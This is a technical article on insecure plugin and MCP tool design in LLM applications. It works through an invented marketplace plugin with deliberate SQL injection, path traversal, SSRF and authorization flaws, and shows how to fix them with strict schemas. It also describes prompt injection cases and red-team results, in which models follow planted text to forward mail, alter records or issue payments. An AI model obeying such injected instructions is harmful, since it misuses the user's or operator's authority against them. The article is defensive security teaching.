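# Insecure plugin design in LLM applications, and finding plugin flaws with static, dynamic and interactive testing

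## What plugins are and how a model calls them

A large language model (LLM) takes in and produces text, so it cannot look up an order, save a file or open a web page on its own. A plugin is software that the model can call to do these things. The model's output names a function and the values to run it with, and ordinary code then queries a database, writes to a disk or sends a request over a network. If that code acts on the values without checking them, or has more permissions than it needs, anyone who can influence the text the model reads may be able to misuse the plugin. OWASP, a foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, named this weakness Insecure Plugin Design in 2023.

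Vendors have given such software many names. ChatGPT had plugins, model providers offer function calling, and many newer products connect to servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to outside software. The security problem is nearly the same for all of them, so "plugin" here refers to any of them. A tool is one callable function that a plugin offers. For example, a calendar plugin might have one tool that lists appointments and another that cancels them.

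### One tool call, step by step

A plugin might have a single tool that downloads a web page. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026), a study of security flaws in MCP servers, uses a tool of this kind as its running example, based on a real server with a published vulnerability.

Before the model can call anything, it needs a description of what there is to call. The application (the chat program or coding assistant that the user sees) obtains a list of tools from the plugin and places it in the model's context, meaning the text that the model processes before it writes. Each tool comes with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema. The schema is a machine-readable description of the tool's parameters, which are its named inputs, with their types and limits. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification requires JSON Schema, a widely used notation for this purpose. For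 the page-fetching tool, a short definition looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "fetch_html",
  "description": "Download a web page and return its HTML",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "url": { "type": "string", "description": "Address of the page" }
    },
    "required": ["url"]
  }
}
```

The tool has one required parameter, `url`, whose value can be any text. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a survey of MCP servers on the public internet, points out that the model relies on free-text descriptions to select a tool and treats them as trusted context.

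Suppose the user now wants a summary of a news page. The model writes a structured request that contains the tool's name and an argument for each parameter, an argument being the value for that parameter in this one call. Nothing has happened outside the model yet, because the request is only text. The application parses it and passes it on to the plugin. Under MCP, the core of the message takes this form:

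```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "fetch_html",
    "arguments": { "url": "https://example.com/news" }
  }
}
```

The first lines follow JSON-RPC, a general convention for calling functions by message, and the application filled them in. The model supplied only the tool's name and the address. The address may have come from the user, the model's training or a document the model had just processed, and the message doesn't record which.

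The plugin matches the tool's name to a handler, the code that carries out calls to that tool. In the example from Hou and colleagues, the server first checks the arguments against a second, stricter schema, which accepts only well-formed web addresses. It then rejects addresses on private networks before sending the request.

The handler runs with the plugin's own permissions. It acts on what the model wrote using the plugin's database account and network connection, since the model has neither. What those permissions allow depends on where the plugin runs. Padilla describes how an application launches local MCP servers on the user's machine, where they run under the user's identity and can read the user's files. A remote server is a long-running web service, often on a cloud platform, with the credentials and network access its operator gave it. The same page-fetching tool might therefore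 reach a router's settings page on a home network if it runs locally, or a company's internal services if it runs remotely.

Finally, the handler returns its result, here the page's HTML, and the application adds it to the model's context. The model then writes either an answer for the user or another tool call. An agent is an application that lets a model repeat this loop many times to pursue a goal. Each result informs the next request, so a web page fetched in the first round can influence the arguments of the tool call in the second.

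### From ChatGPT plugins to MCP

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT plugins in March 2023. A developer published a web service along with a description of its functions, and the model behind ChatGPT used the description to write requests to the service. These plugins worked only inside ChatGPT. In June 2023 OpenAI added function calling to its API, which developers could use in any application. The developer gave a model a list of functions with schemas, and the model returned a function name and arguments as structured data. The developer's code then ran the function. OpenAI retired ChatGPT plugins in 2024, but function calling spread to other providers.

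Before MCP, each development team had to wire up its own tools, and a connector for one framework often did not fit another. According to Hou and colleagues, Anthropic introduced MCP in late 2024 to deal with this incompatibility. The standard defines three roles. The host is the application the user sees. The client is a component inside the host that communicates with a plugin. The server is the plugin itself. A client sends a `tools/list` message to find out what tools a server offers and a `tools/call` message to run one of them. Servers can also offer ready-made prompts and data to read.

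The protocol changed in July 2026. Under the previous version, a client first sent an `initialize` message, and the server could issue a session number that every later request had to repeat. In the new version, a tool call is a single self-contained request that any running copy of the server can handle (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server that has to remember something between calls now issues a handle, an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary tool argument. The handle is therefore another security-relevant value that the model writes. It could refer to somebody else's open file or shopping basket, so it needs as much scrutiny as a file name.

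Estimates of the number of MCP servers depend on which servers are counted. Hou and colleagues report nearly 60,000 within 16 months of the launch, or by roughly March 2026. Padilla cites a figure from Censys, a company that scans the internet, of more than 21,000 publicly accessible MCP endpoints by May 2026. The two figures are compatible because an internet scan doesn't detect a server that runs on somebody's laptop. Neither figure measures how many servers people use. In July 2026, Padilla sent protocol messages to candidate addresses and confirmed only 640 production MCP servers over four rounds of measurement. Of the 464 confirmed in the third round, 41.6% were gone three days later. These findings suggest that tens of thousands of servers exist and that many are short-lived.

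### Prompt injection and the flaws behind it

A model receives its instructions and its data in the same stream of text. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man explains that a model cannot reliably tell the two apart unless the design of the application enforces the difference. Prompt injection is text that exploits this to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the conversation. It is indirect when it arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result, in which case the user may be the victim. In an example from OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an assistant summarises a user's incoming mail, and a malicious message causes it to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The security practitioner rharang, in *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, considers indirect injection the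 more important kind in practice. It is also harder for a plugin builder to defend against, because checking who the user is does not stop it.

Prompt injection gives an attacker influence over the arguments, but whether any harm follows depends on the handler. Software security has standard terms for describing how the handler treats those arguments. A source is a point where untrusted data enters a program. A sink is an operation that does harm if untrusted data reaches it. A guard is a check or transformation meant to make a value safe before it reaches the sink. In the page-fetching plugin, the source is the set of arguments in the incoming message, the sink is the outgoing web request, and the guard is the check that refuses private addresses. The server that Hou and colleagues used as their example had such a guard, yet its flaw still received an entry, CVE-2025-65513, in CVE, the public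 catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. A reviewer who finds a guard in the code therefore still has to establish which values it stops.

Untrusted data also flows from the plugin back to the model. The plugin returns the downloaded page in the tool result, which the model then processes. Hou and colleagues treat this as a second path with its own source and sink. In one of their cases, CVE-2025-53355, a server for managing Kubernetes (a system that runs software across many machines) returned log content that could influence a later tool call.

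Four flaws account for much of the damage that an unchecked argument can do.

| Flaw | Sink | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | A query in SQL, the standard database language | Part of the argument becomes part of the query's logic and changes which records it reads or alters |
| Command injection | A command to the operating system | Part of the argument runs as a command in its own right |
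| Path traversal | Opening or writing a file | A file name leads outside the folder that the program is meant to use |
| Server-side request forgery (SSRF) | An outgoing network request | The server contacts an address its owner did not intend, often inside a private network |

The first two are injection flaws in the strict sense, since the program reads data as part of a command. In path traversal and SSRF, the value remains data, a valid file name or address, but points to the wrong place. Separating data from commands therefore prevents SQL injection but does not block a well-formed address on an internal network.

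None of the four is new or unique to language models. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* lists all of them among the possible results of passing a model's output to other software without checking it. They also occur in real plugins. For example, in CVE-2025-53107, which Hou and colleagues cite, inputs to a plugin for the version-control system Git could reach a function that executes system commands.

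The flaws are old, so the methods for finding them are too. Static application security testing (SAST) examines a program's code without running it. Dynamic application security testing (DAST) sends inputs to the running program and checks its behaviour from outside. Interactive application security testing (IAST) monitors the program from inside while tests run.

### How OWASP has classified the risk

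OWASP's "top ten" lists rank the risks that its contributors consider most serious in a given kind of software, and organisations use them to set priorities. The 2023 list for LLM applications ranked Insecure Plugin Design seventh. OWASP's *LLM07* says that the model calls plugins automatically, and that plugins are likely to accept free text from it with no validation or type checking. An attacker can then construct a malicious request, with consequences up to remote code execution (running code of the attacker's choice on the plugin's machine). The harm is often greater where access control is weak because a plugin blindly trusts other plugins or treats every input as the end user's. The entry also lists five vulnerable patterns, calls for strict parameters and minimal permissions, and recommends static, dynamic and interactive testing (SAST, DAST and IAST).

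In a tool call, the application relays the model's request, and the handler receives the arguments before anything happens to a database or a file. Either can check the request and refuse it. OWASP's statement that there is "no application control over the execution" of plugins therefore goes too far, though it fits a plugin whose builders left those checks out.

Insecure Plugin Design does not appear in the 2025 edition, where System Prompt Leakage is seventh. In announcing that edition, OWASP (2024) said it had expanded the entry on Excessive Agency because newer designs give models more autonomy. It did not name a successor to Insecure Plugin Design, but comparing the texts shows that two entries now cover the subject. Excessive Agency covers what a plugin can do, including needless functions, needless permissions and actions without human approval, and repeats the advice to use all three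 kinds of testing. Improper Output Handling covers what happens when the model's text reaches a shell, a query or a file path. rharang, who contributed to the earlier edition, would rename Excessive Agency "Failure to Implement Least Privilege", after the rule that a component gets only the permissions its task requires. On that reading, a developer who consults only Excessive Agency will learn a lot about permissions but much less about validating arguments.

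OWASP's 2025 entries only partly cover plugins from outside suppliers. The 2023 text covered only plugins that an organisation builds itself and left bought-in ones to the entry on supply chains, but *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* concentrates on third-party models, data and software packages. Excessive Agency covers part of the gap with the example of a third-party extension that a developer adopts to read documents but that can also modify and delete them.

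OWASP (2026) dates the current edition of its LLM Top 10 to 3 August 2026. Of the two risks that cover insecure plugin design, Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third and Improper Output Handling fell from fifth to tenth, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The new ranking draws on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, a security company that backs the list, said in the OWASP (2026) announcement that the incident data and expert opinion match most clearly on Excessive Agency. Improper Output Handling's low rank is a poor reason to worry less about the arguments a model passes to plugins. The list ranks risks across all kinds of LLM applications, including many with no plugins, and does not measure how often a particular database tool is open to SQL injection.

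OWASP has also produced two narrower lists. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) presents the list for agents as an attempt to go deeper than Excessive Agency did. The list's second entry, Tool Misuse, covers agents that misuse legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. The fifth, Unexpected Code Execution, covers agents that generate or run unsafe code without isolation or review.

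OWASP's list for MCP, still labeled a beta, is closest to the 2023 wording. Its fifth entry, Command Injection & Execution, covers commands, API calls or code built from untrusted input without proper validation, whether the input comes from a user, retrieved text or a third party. Separate entries cover permissions that grow over time and missing checks on identity and authority. A tester who needs a current heading for a finding can file an unchecked argument under Improper Output Handling, or under the MCP list's fifth entry if it ends up in a command. A plugin's database account with more privileges than it needs can go under Excessive Agency.

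## Why values written by a model cannot be trusted

Anyone looking for these flaws in a particular plugin needs a list of places to check, with one row for every parameter of every tool. Each row lists who can influence the value, which operation receives it, and whose permissions that operation uses.

### The order desk, a worked example

Suppose an online marketplace gives its customers a chat assistant, and the assistant reaches the marketplace's systems through a plugin called the order desk. The plugin is invented, with one deliberate flaw in each of its four tools. `find_orders` searches a customer's orders. `save_report` writes a summary of an order to a folder that the accounts team uses. `fetch_invoice` downloads an invoice from a seller's website, and `refund` returns money. In simplified form, the handlers look like this:

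```python
def find_orders(session, filter):
    sql = f"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = {session.customer_id} AND "
    return db.query(sql + filter)

def save_report(session, order_id, name):
    order = own_order(session, order_id)     # refuses other customers' orders
    write_file("/srv/reports/" + name, summary(order))

def fetch_invoice(session, url):
    if looks_private(url):                   # examines only the text of the URL
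        raise Refused()
    return http_get(url)

def refund(session, order_id: int, amount: Decimal):
    return payments.refund(order_id, amount) # no check of whose order it is
```

The `session` value comes from the customer's login, so the handlers have a reliable record of who is signed in. The model writes all the other values.

`find_orders` limits the search to the customer's own orders, but then appends the filter as SQL, which can contain logic that cancels the limit. `save_report` joins the name to the folder path without checking where the resulting path leads. `fetch_invoice` rejects any URL that looks private, but an ordinary domain name can point to a private address, and a public page can redirect to one. `refund` checks only that the order number is a whole number and the amount is a decimal, so another customer's order number also passes.

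| Parameter | Who can influence the value | Operation that receives it | Whose permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find_orders`: `filter` | The customer; a seller whose product text the model has processed | SQL query | The plugin's database account, which can read and change every table |
| `save_report`: `order_id` | The customer; a seller whose message mentions an order number | Order lookup with an ownership check | The plugin's database account |
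| `save_report`: `name` | The customer; a seller whose product name ends up in the file name | File write | The plugin's account on the server |
| `fetch_invoice`: `url` | The seller who hosts the invoice; the customer | Outgoing web request | The server's network access, including internal services |
| `refund`: `order_id` | The customer; the author of any message or invoice in the context | Payment request | The marketplace's payment account |
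| `refund`: `amount` | The seller, through the total on the invoice; the customer | Payment request | The marketplace's payment account |

The second column lists only the most likely routes. The model writes all six arguments from the same context, so a seller's invoice could affect the file name as well as the amount. None of the operations in the last column runs with the customer's own permissions.

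Not every attacker types into the chat. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by their access. An external attacker can only plant content where an agent may find it, a user-level attacker can write some of the agent's input, and an internal attacker can tamper with components such as the model or its stored memory. External attackers don't always need prompt injection. The paper lists malicious data as a separate route, with attacker-supplied values for financial parameters as one example. If a seller's invoice states a false total and the model copies it into `amount`, a filter that searches for suspicious instructions would find nothing, because the invoice contains no hidden instruction.

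### Why the model is not a security boundary

An application cannot rely on a language model to pass on only proper requests. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why. A database engine handles instructions and stored data differently, so a programmer can mark a value as data and the engine will never run it. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. Training can make it more likely to favour the developer's instructions, but cannot guarantee that it will. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers can fix SQL injection.

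David C suggests estimating the damage by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the tools, which is useful for the inventory. For the order desk, that means picturing a hostile seller who can call `refund` at will. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the assistant from issuing any refund after it had processed a seller's invoice. Many product teams would resist such a restriction, but the rule does show which combinations of tools deserve the most attention.

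### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than the party it acts for and that this party can lead into misusing it. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records.

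The compiler had permission to write to that file, although the user did not. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's having authority from two sources, the user and its own licence for the folder, with no way to specify which it was using for which file. Checking for the billing file's name would have protected only that file. Hardy's preferred remedy was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A file name only identifies the file, just as the order number in `refund` only identifies an order. The marketplace's payment account supplies the authority for the refund, regardless of who requests it.

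*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) states the condition formally. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. A confused deputy attack occurs when (user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R, and the agent accesses the target anyway. In the paper's example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an assistant for everyone's salaries. The assistant has access and runs the query with its own permissions. In the order desk, the pair of a customer and somebody else's order is also not in R. The `refund` handler could check for this because `session` identifies the customer. `save_report` already makes this check.

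The definition does not cover a customer who is entitled to an action but never wanted it. Suppose a customer asks only when a parcel will arrive, but text in a seller's message leads the model to refund part of the order. The ownership check passes because the order is the customer's own. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data through web requests, locates the ambiguity in what the user intended. In the attack it describes, the attacker writes content that influences how the model composes the URL, without setting the URL parameter or needing to know the tool's parameter format. A reviewer therefore can't treat `fetch_invoice` as safe just because no outsider sets its `url` directly.

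Less of the user's original request reaches the handler as the chain between them grows longer. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that requests a payment, and the agent passes this request to a finance agent without the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential, authenticates the caller correctly and makes the payment. Nothing in the call shows that the request came from an email and not from the user.

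A handler can check authority by comparing the customer with the owner of the order, using data it already has. It cannot determine from the number 1042 who wanted order 1042 refunded, so checking intent requires something from outside the arguments, such as a confirmation from the customer or a record of where the value came from.

### OWASP's five patterns

The 2023 entry on Insecure Plugin Design lists five patterns that make a plugin vulnerable. They work well for a second pass over the inventory because a reviewer can recognise several from the schema alone.

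A plugin may take all its input in a single text field. The handler has to work out which part is a date, which is a name and which is a command, and no type or limit applies to any of them. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker sends crafted input to such a field, uses the error messages to identify the software behind it, and exploits that software's known vulnerabilities. The `filter` parameter has a milder form of this problem, because it packs status, date and price into one string.

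A plugin parameter meant to adjust one configuration setting may accept a string that replaces all of them. OWASP describes a plugin that searches a vector store (a database for finding text by similarity of meaning) and accepts the connection string as an argument. An attacker who changes the host or the store's name can read data that belongs to others. In another scenario, a weather plugin accepts the base address of the weather service. An attacker can substitute their own domain, and the plugin will pass the model whatever that domain returns.

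`find_orders` is a clear example of a plugin that accepts raw SQL or program code. OWASP describes the same design, with a filter appended to an existing query. Parameterised queries, the standard defence against SQL injection, don't solve the problem here because they keep values separate from the query's logic, and this argument is meant to be logic. The tool has to stop accepting SQL, or something has to analyse the SQL it receives.

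*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of this pattern. The researchers built a job board with a chatbot on LangChain, a popular framework for LLM applications. The model wrote a complete SQL query for each question, and the application ran it through an account with full access to the database. With LangChain's default prompt, the chatbot altered or deleted records on request. The researchers then added prompt instructions forbidding changes to the data. A simple attempt to override them failed, but a more elaborate one succeeded in all 30 runs. The researchers also added an instruction limiting answers to the signed-in user's own records, but got around it by claiming in the chat to be somebody else.

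They also planted text in a job advert. When the victim later asked an ordinary question about the adverts, the chatbot replaced the victim's email address in the database with the attacker's. Five of the seven models tested could run both versions of the chatbot reliably, and the restricted-prompt attacks worked on all five, except that GPT-4 resisted the change of email address. Those models and the success rates are now long out of date, but the attacks still show the weakness of the chatbot's design, in which the only access control was a sentence in a prompt.

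OWASP's next pattern is authentication without explicit authorization for the particular plugin. Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization establishes what that caller may do. `refund` needs a more specific check, since a customer may have permission to use the tool but not for this order. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, another framework called LlamaIndex, and a toolkit for the payment company Stripe. All of them let a developer choose which tools a model can call, but by default none checks whether a call with these particular values is allowed before it runs. Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, using an account number of the right type, and LangChain executed the call against a simulated payment system.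 Developers can add the missing check, so not every application built on these frameworks is vulnerable.

The last pattern is treating everything the model writes as if the user had written it. In OWASP's scenario, an indirect prompt injection makes a code management plugin transfer ownership of the user's repositories and lock the user out. All four order desk tools follow this pattern. `session` identifies the customer correctly, but the handlers then attribute every argument to that customer.

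The path traversal in `save_report` loosely fits the last of these patterns and none of the others. The tool's `name` is a separate parameter, contains no code and sets no configuration. OWASP's general advice to validate inputs covers the flaw, but a reviewer who looks only for the five patterns could easily approve the tool.

### Flaw types in published MCP vulnerabilities

That omission matters because path traversal is common in published vulnerabilities. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) presents a dataset of flaws in MCP software. A search of the CVE catalogue for "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol" in entries disclosed between January 2025 and February 2026 returned 119 records, or 108 without duplicates and void entries. Of these, 72 did not concern the protocol, because the abbreviation has other meanings, for instance in chip packaging. Eight more mentioned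 the protocol only in passing and four were incomplete or unconfirmed, which left 24.

The records cover servers, client applications and software development kits (shared code that developers build on). Only the 11 server records concern plugins in the strict sense, so the table gives their counts separately, using the labels He and colleagues gave each record.

| Flaw type | All 24 records | 11 server records |
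|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 7 | 2 |
| Path traversal | 5 | 5 |
| Remote code execution | 4 | 1 |
| Unauthorized access | 2 | 1 |
| DNS rebinding (a web page changes where its domain name points, to reach a private server) | 2 | 1 |
| Other types, one record each | 4 | 1 |

Command injection is the most common flaw overall, but in servers it is path traversal. He and colleagues attribute 18 of the 24 flaws, and eight of the 11 in servers, to insufficient input validation. Even experienced developers make these mistakes. Three of the server records concern Anthropic's own Git server. In one, CVE-2025-68145, the operator could confine the server to a single repository, but the server did not properly check the path argument against that limit. `save_report` has a cruder version of the same flaw.

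SQL injection and SSRF have no row, although they account for two of the order desk's four flaws. Their absence doesn't show that they are rare in plugins, because the search evidently missed known cases or the filters removed them. The 24 records omit CVE-2025-65513, the flaw in the page-fetching server that Hou and colleagues used as their example, and CVE-2025-49596, a critical flaw in Anthropic's MCP Inspector that He and colleagues themselves mention in their review of earlier work.

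He and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and leaves out flaws that developers fixed without public notice. They rate 21 of the 24 flaws critical or high in severity, though this may partly reflect which flaws people report. The dataset also doesn't show what share of servers contain these flaws, so it can help testers decide where to look first but can't be used to estimate how likely a given plugin is to be vulnerable.

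### Will better models refuse bad arguments?

Models have become much harder to hijack since 2023, and a plugin builder might reasonably hope that this will solve the problem. Anthropic reported strong results for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The security company Gray Swan tested the model on 37 scenarios with attacks taken from public competitions. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time overall and 0.0% of the time in the scenarios built around tool use. The success rate was 9.2% against the best model from another developer and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat its predecessor on every prompt injection test.

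Those attacks were fixed in advance, but Gray Swan also ran an automated attacker that had trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. Given 200 attempts at each scenario, it succeeded at least once in 31 of them against Fable 5.1. When Anthropic switched on probes that scan for injected instructions, the attacker still succeeded in 18. Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive test, since real attackers rarely know the target so well or get so many tries. Newer models did not always do better, as the attacker succeeded in only seven scenarios against the older Claude Sonnet 5 without the probes.

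A low attack success rate also offers less protection when the attack is easy to repeat. Fable 5.1's attack success rate for a single attempt on the fixed benchmark was 0.1%. If that rate carried over to the marketplace, a seller who sent the same message to 10,000 customers could expect it to work about ten times.

A plugin's builder often can't choose which model calls it. Mellafe Zuvic reports a comparison of 27 models, scored by how often they attempted an unauthorised call when the attacker presented it as part of the user's task. The average was 0.189 for 15 flagship models and 0.603 for 12 cheaper models suited to high-volume work. The scores behind these averages vary widely, the averages have no confidence intervals, and the scores count attempts rather than completed thefts. Still, a plugin that is safe only with the best models is risky for a company that may switch to a cheaper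 one. He and colleagues note that attackers can also exploit server flaws directly, without a model, for example if they can send requests straight to the server.

Studies of the arguments that models write give little reason to rely on the model as a filter. ToFu, which presents a system for testing plugins, found that models can be made to repeat arguments supplied to them. VIPER-MCP, which presents another, found that models often rewrite odd arguments, but not reliably.

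Even a model that never obeyed injected instructions would not make `refund` safe. A customer may enter somebody else's order number by mistake, or a dishonest one may do it on purpose. In both cases the number looks plausible, and the model has no grounds to refuse unless the application supplies the order's owner. The marketplace's database records the owner, so the handler can look it up before issuing the refund.

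## Defining strict parameters

Much of the danger in the order desk comes from parameters that accept more than the tool needs. For example, `find_orders` accepts arbitrary SQL, which a customer doesn't need to see recent unshipped orders. OWASP's first recommendation for Insecure Plugin Design is that plugins should, wherever possible, take separate, typed inputs and check their types and ranges. For validation details, OWASP refers developers to its Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a catalogue of requirements that a reviewer can check an application against. A team can turn the relevant requirements into acceptance criteria for each row of the parameter inventory.

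### Narrowing each input

A builder can start by asking whether the model needs to supply a value. The customer's identity, for instance, comes from `session`, so no order desk tool should have a `customer_id` parameter. Each remaining value gets its own parameter with the narrowest type that fits. Numbers need a minimum and a maximum. Text needs a maximum length and, if possible, a pattern of permitted characters. If the possible values are few and known in advance, the schema should list them.

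The present schema for `find_orders` does none of this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "filter": { "type": "string", "description": "SQL conditions for the search" }
  },
  "required": ["filter"]
}
```

A stricter version replaces the filter with the choices that customers need:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "status": { "type": "string", "enum": ["open", "shipped", "delivered", "returned"] },
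    "days_back": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 90 },
    "sort": { "type": "string", "enum": ["newest", "oldest", "highest_total"] }
  },
  "required": ["status", "days_back", "sort"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `enum` keyword restricts a value to a fixed list. The last line forbids undeclared fields, which JSON Schema allows by default. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends this setting even for tools with no parameters, because a schema that specifies only the object type accepts any object.

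The single `days_back` parameter also prevents a date range that ends before it begins, which separate start and end dates would allow. Inference.net's *Function calling* more generally recommends structuring inputs so that a caller cannot express an invalid combination.

With four statuses, 90 possible periods and three sort orders, the new schema permits 4 × 90 × 3 = 1,080 different calls. A test suite can send them all in 54 seconds at 20 calls a second, and confirm that each returned order belongs to the signed-in customer. If all three parameters were optional, the total would be 5 × 91 × 4 = 1,820, which is still manageable. The suite should repeat the run for a few customers with different order histories, because the schema limits the arguments but not the data they retrieve.

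The other three tools are harder to narrow:

| Parameter | Stricter definition | What remains to check |
|---|---|---|
| `save_report`: `name` | 1 to 60 letters, digits or hyphens | Whether the file would overwrite another customer's report |
| `fetch_invoice`: `url` | A well-formed `https` address of at most 2,000 characters | Where the address leads |
| `refund`, `save_report`: `order_id` | A positive whole number | Whose order it is |
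| `refund`: `amount` | A whole number of cents, from 1 to 50,000 | Whether the order cost that much and the customer wants the refund |

The new definition of `amount` rejects negative refunds, which a plain decimal type accepts. Defining `url` more strictly helps little, because a harmful address can still be well formed. If the marketplace already stores the location of each invoice, the tool should take an order number instead of a URL and look up the address.

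Hou and colleagues make a similar distinction in MCP-BiFlow, their static analyser for MCP servers. The analyser stops treating a value as attacker-controlled once validation restricts it to a fixed list of safe values, but not if validation only checks that the value is a URL.

When a value doesn't fit the parameter's definition, the server should reject the call rather than repair the value. If a server reduces 5,000 days to 90 without reporting the change, the model may present the result as the customer's complete history. Deleting forbidden characters is riskier still, because the characters on either side can then form the sequence the server was supposed to remove.

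Rejecting invalid input is less disruptive when the caller is a model rather than a person, since a model can correct the input and retry. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, an out-of-range value produces a tool execution error, which the client should pass to the model. A good error message includes the parameter's name and limits, for example that `days_back` must be a whole number from 1 to 90. It should leave out database errors, which can help an attacker. The specification also requires servers to rate-limit calls, which restricts how many variations an attacker can try.

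### A second layer for free text

Some requests, such as one for open orders above 50 euros, don't fit three parameters, and they can vary from customer to customer. For these, OWASP recommends a second layer of typed calls. The plugin accepts text, parses it into a small set of permitted operations, and validates each one before anything reaches the database.

A more flexible search tool for the order desk could work as follows:

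```python
FIELDS = {  # field: (permitted operators, check on the value)
    "status":      ({"is": "="}, one_of("open", "shipped", "delivered", "returned")),
    "total_cents": ({"over": ">", "under": "<"}, integer_between(0, 1_000_000)),
}

def search_orders(session, text):
    sql = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = ?"
    values = [session.customer_id]
    for field, op, value in parse_conditions(text, limit=5):
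        operators, check = FIELDS[field]           # unknown field: error
        sql += f" AND {field} {operators[op]} ?"   # unknown operator: error
        values.append(check(value))                # value out of range: error
    return db.query(sql, values)
```

The parser turns the text into at most five conditions, each with a field, an operator and a value, and rejects anything else. The handler looks up each field and operator in its own table, so the model's output cannot add a new kind of condition. It builds the query from the approved parts and passes the values separately through question-mark placeholders. `AND` joins every condition to the check on the customer's own number, so a condition can only narrow the search.

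Some teams would use another language model as the parser. This can work, but ordinary code still has to validate every condition because the second model's output is no more trustworthy than the first's.

The model can also write the typed conditions directly. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) shows a query tool whose schema has fields for the table, columns, conditions and sort order. Each condition has a column, an operator and a value. This design needs no text parser, but the handler must still check each part and restrict the query to the customer's own orders.

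The extra flexibility makes exhaustive testing impossible. The two fields above allow 2,000,006 single conditions, before counting combinations. Testers would have to cover each field and operator, the values at and just beyond each limit, and a selection of combinations.

A tool built to run code cannot use this approach because its argument is a program. Schema limits don't help much either. For such inputs, OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a separate kind of tool, the custom tool, which takes free-form text instead of arguments defined by a schema.

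When free text is unavoidable, OWASP advises inspecting it carefully for calls to harmful methods. Inspection alone is a weak defence, because most programming languages offer many ways to reach the same operation and an inspector has to recognise all of them. The builder should assume that some submitted code will be hostile and run it in an isolated environment with no passwords, keys or network access, only the files the job needs, and limits on time and memory. Before building any of this, the team should ask what users want the code for, since two ordinary tools would be enough if they only need totals and averages.

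### What structured output guarantees

Model providers can force a tool call to fit a schema. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* explains that while the model writes a call, the system allows only tokens that keep it valid under the schema. Without this setting, a booking tool that expects the number 2 might receive the text "2" or "two". OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes a similar feature, and AWS offers one on Amazon Bedrock, its service for running models from several companies.

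None of the three supports all of JSON Schema, and some of the missing parts matter for security:

| Limit in the schema | Anthropic | AWS | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | No | No | Yes, except for fine-tuned models |
| Maximum length for text | No | No | Not among the supported limits |
| Pattern for text | Simple patterns | Simple patterns | Yes, except for fine-tuned models |
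| Closed list | Yes, but capitalisation may differ | Yes | Yes, up to 1,000 values per schema |

The first row applies to the stricter `find_orders` schema. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a request that uses an unsupported limit fails with an error. Most of Anthropic's software helpers avoid the error by moving the limit into the parameter's description, but only some of them check the model's response against the original limit.

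A builder can also replace a range with a closed list, as Anthropic does in an example that lists the whole numbers from 1 to 10. For the order desk, a list of 7, 30 and 90 days would probably satisfy most customers, and it would cut the possible calls from 1,080 to 36.

Anthropic warns that, even with supported rules, a refusal or an answer cut off at the length limit may not match the schema, and a value from a closed list may come back with different capitalisation, usually in a word that follows a space. Lower-case values without spaces, such as `highest_total`, make such changes in capitalisation less likely. The handler can also ignore case when it compares the value with the list, provided it then uses the matching entry from its own list.

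A call that fits the schema may still contain an invented value. OpenAI notes that its models always try to follow the schema and may make something up if the input is unrelated to it. OpenAI's strict mode also requires every parameter to be present, so a model without an order number might write a plausible one, and a refund tool would act on it. If the schema allows null for that parameter, the model can leave it empty and the handler can then request the missing number.

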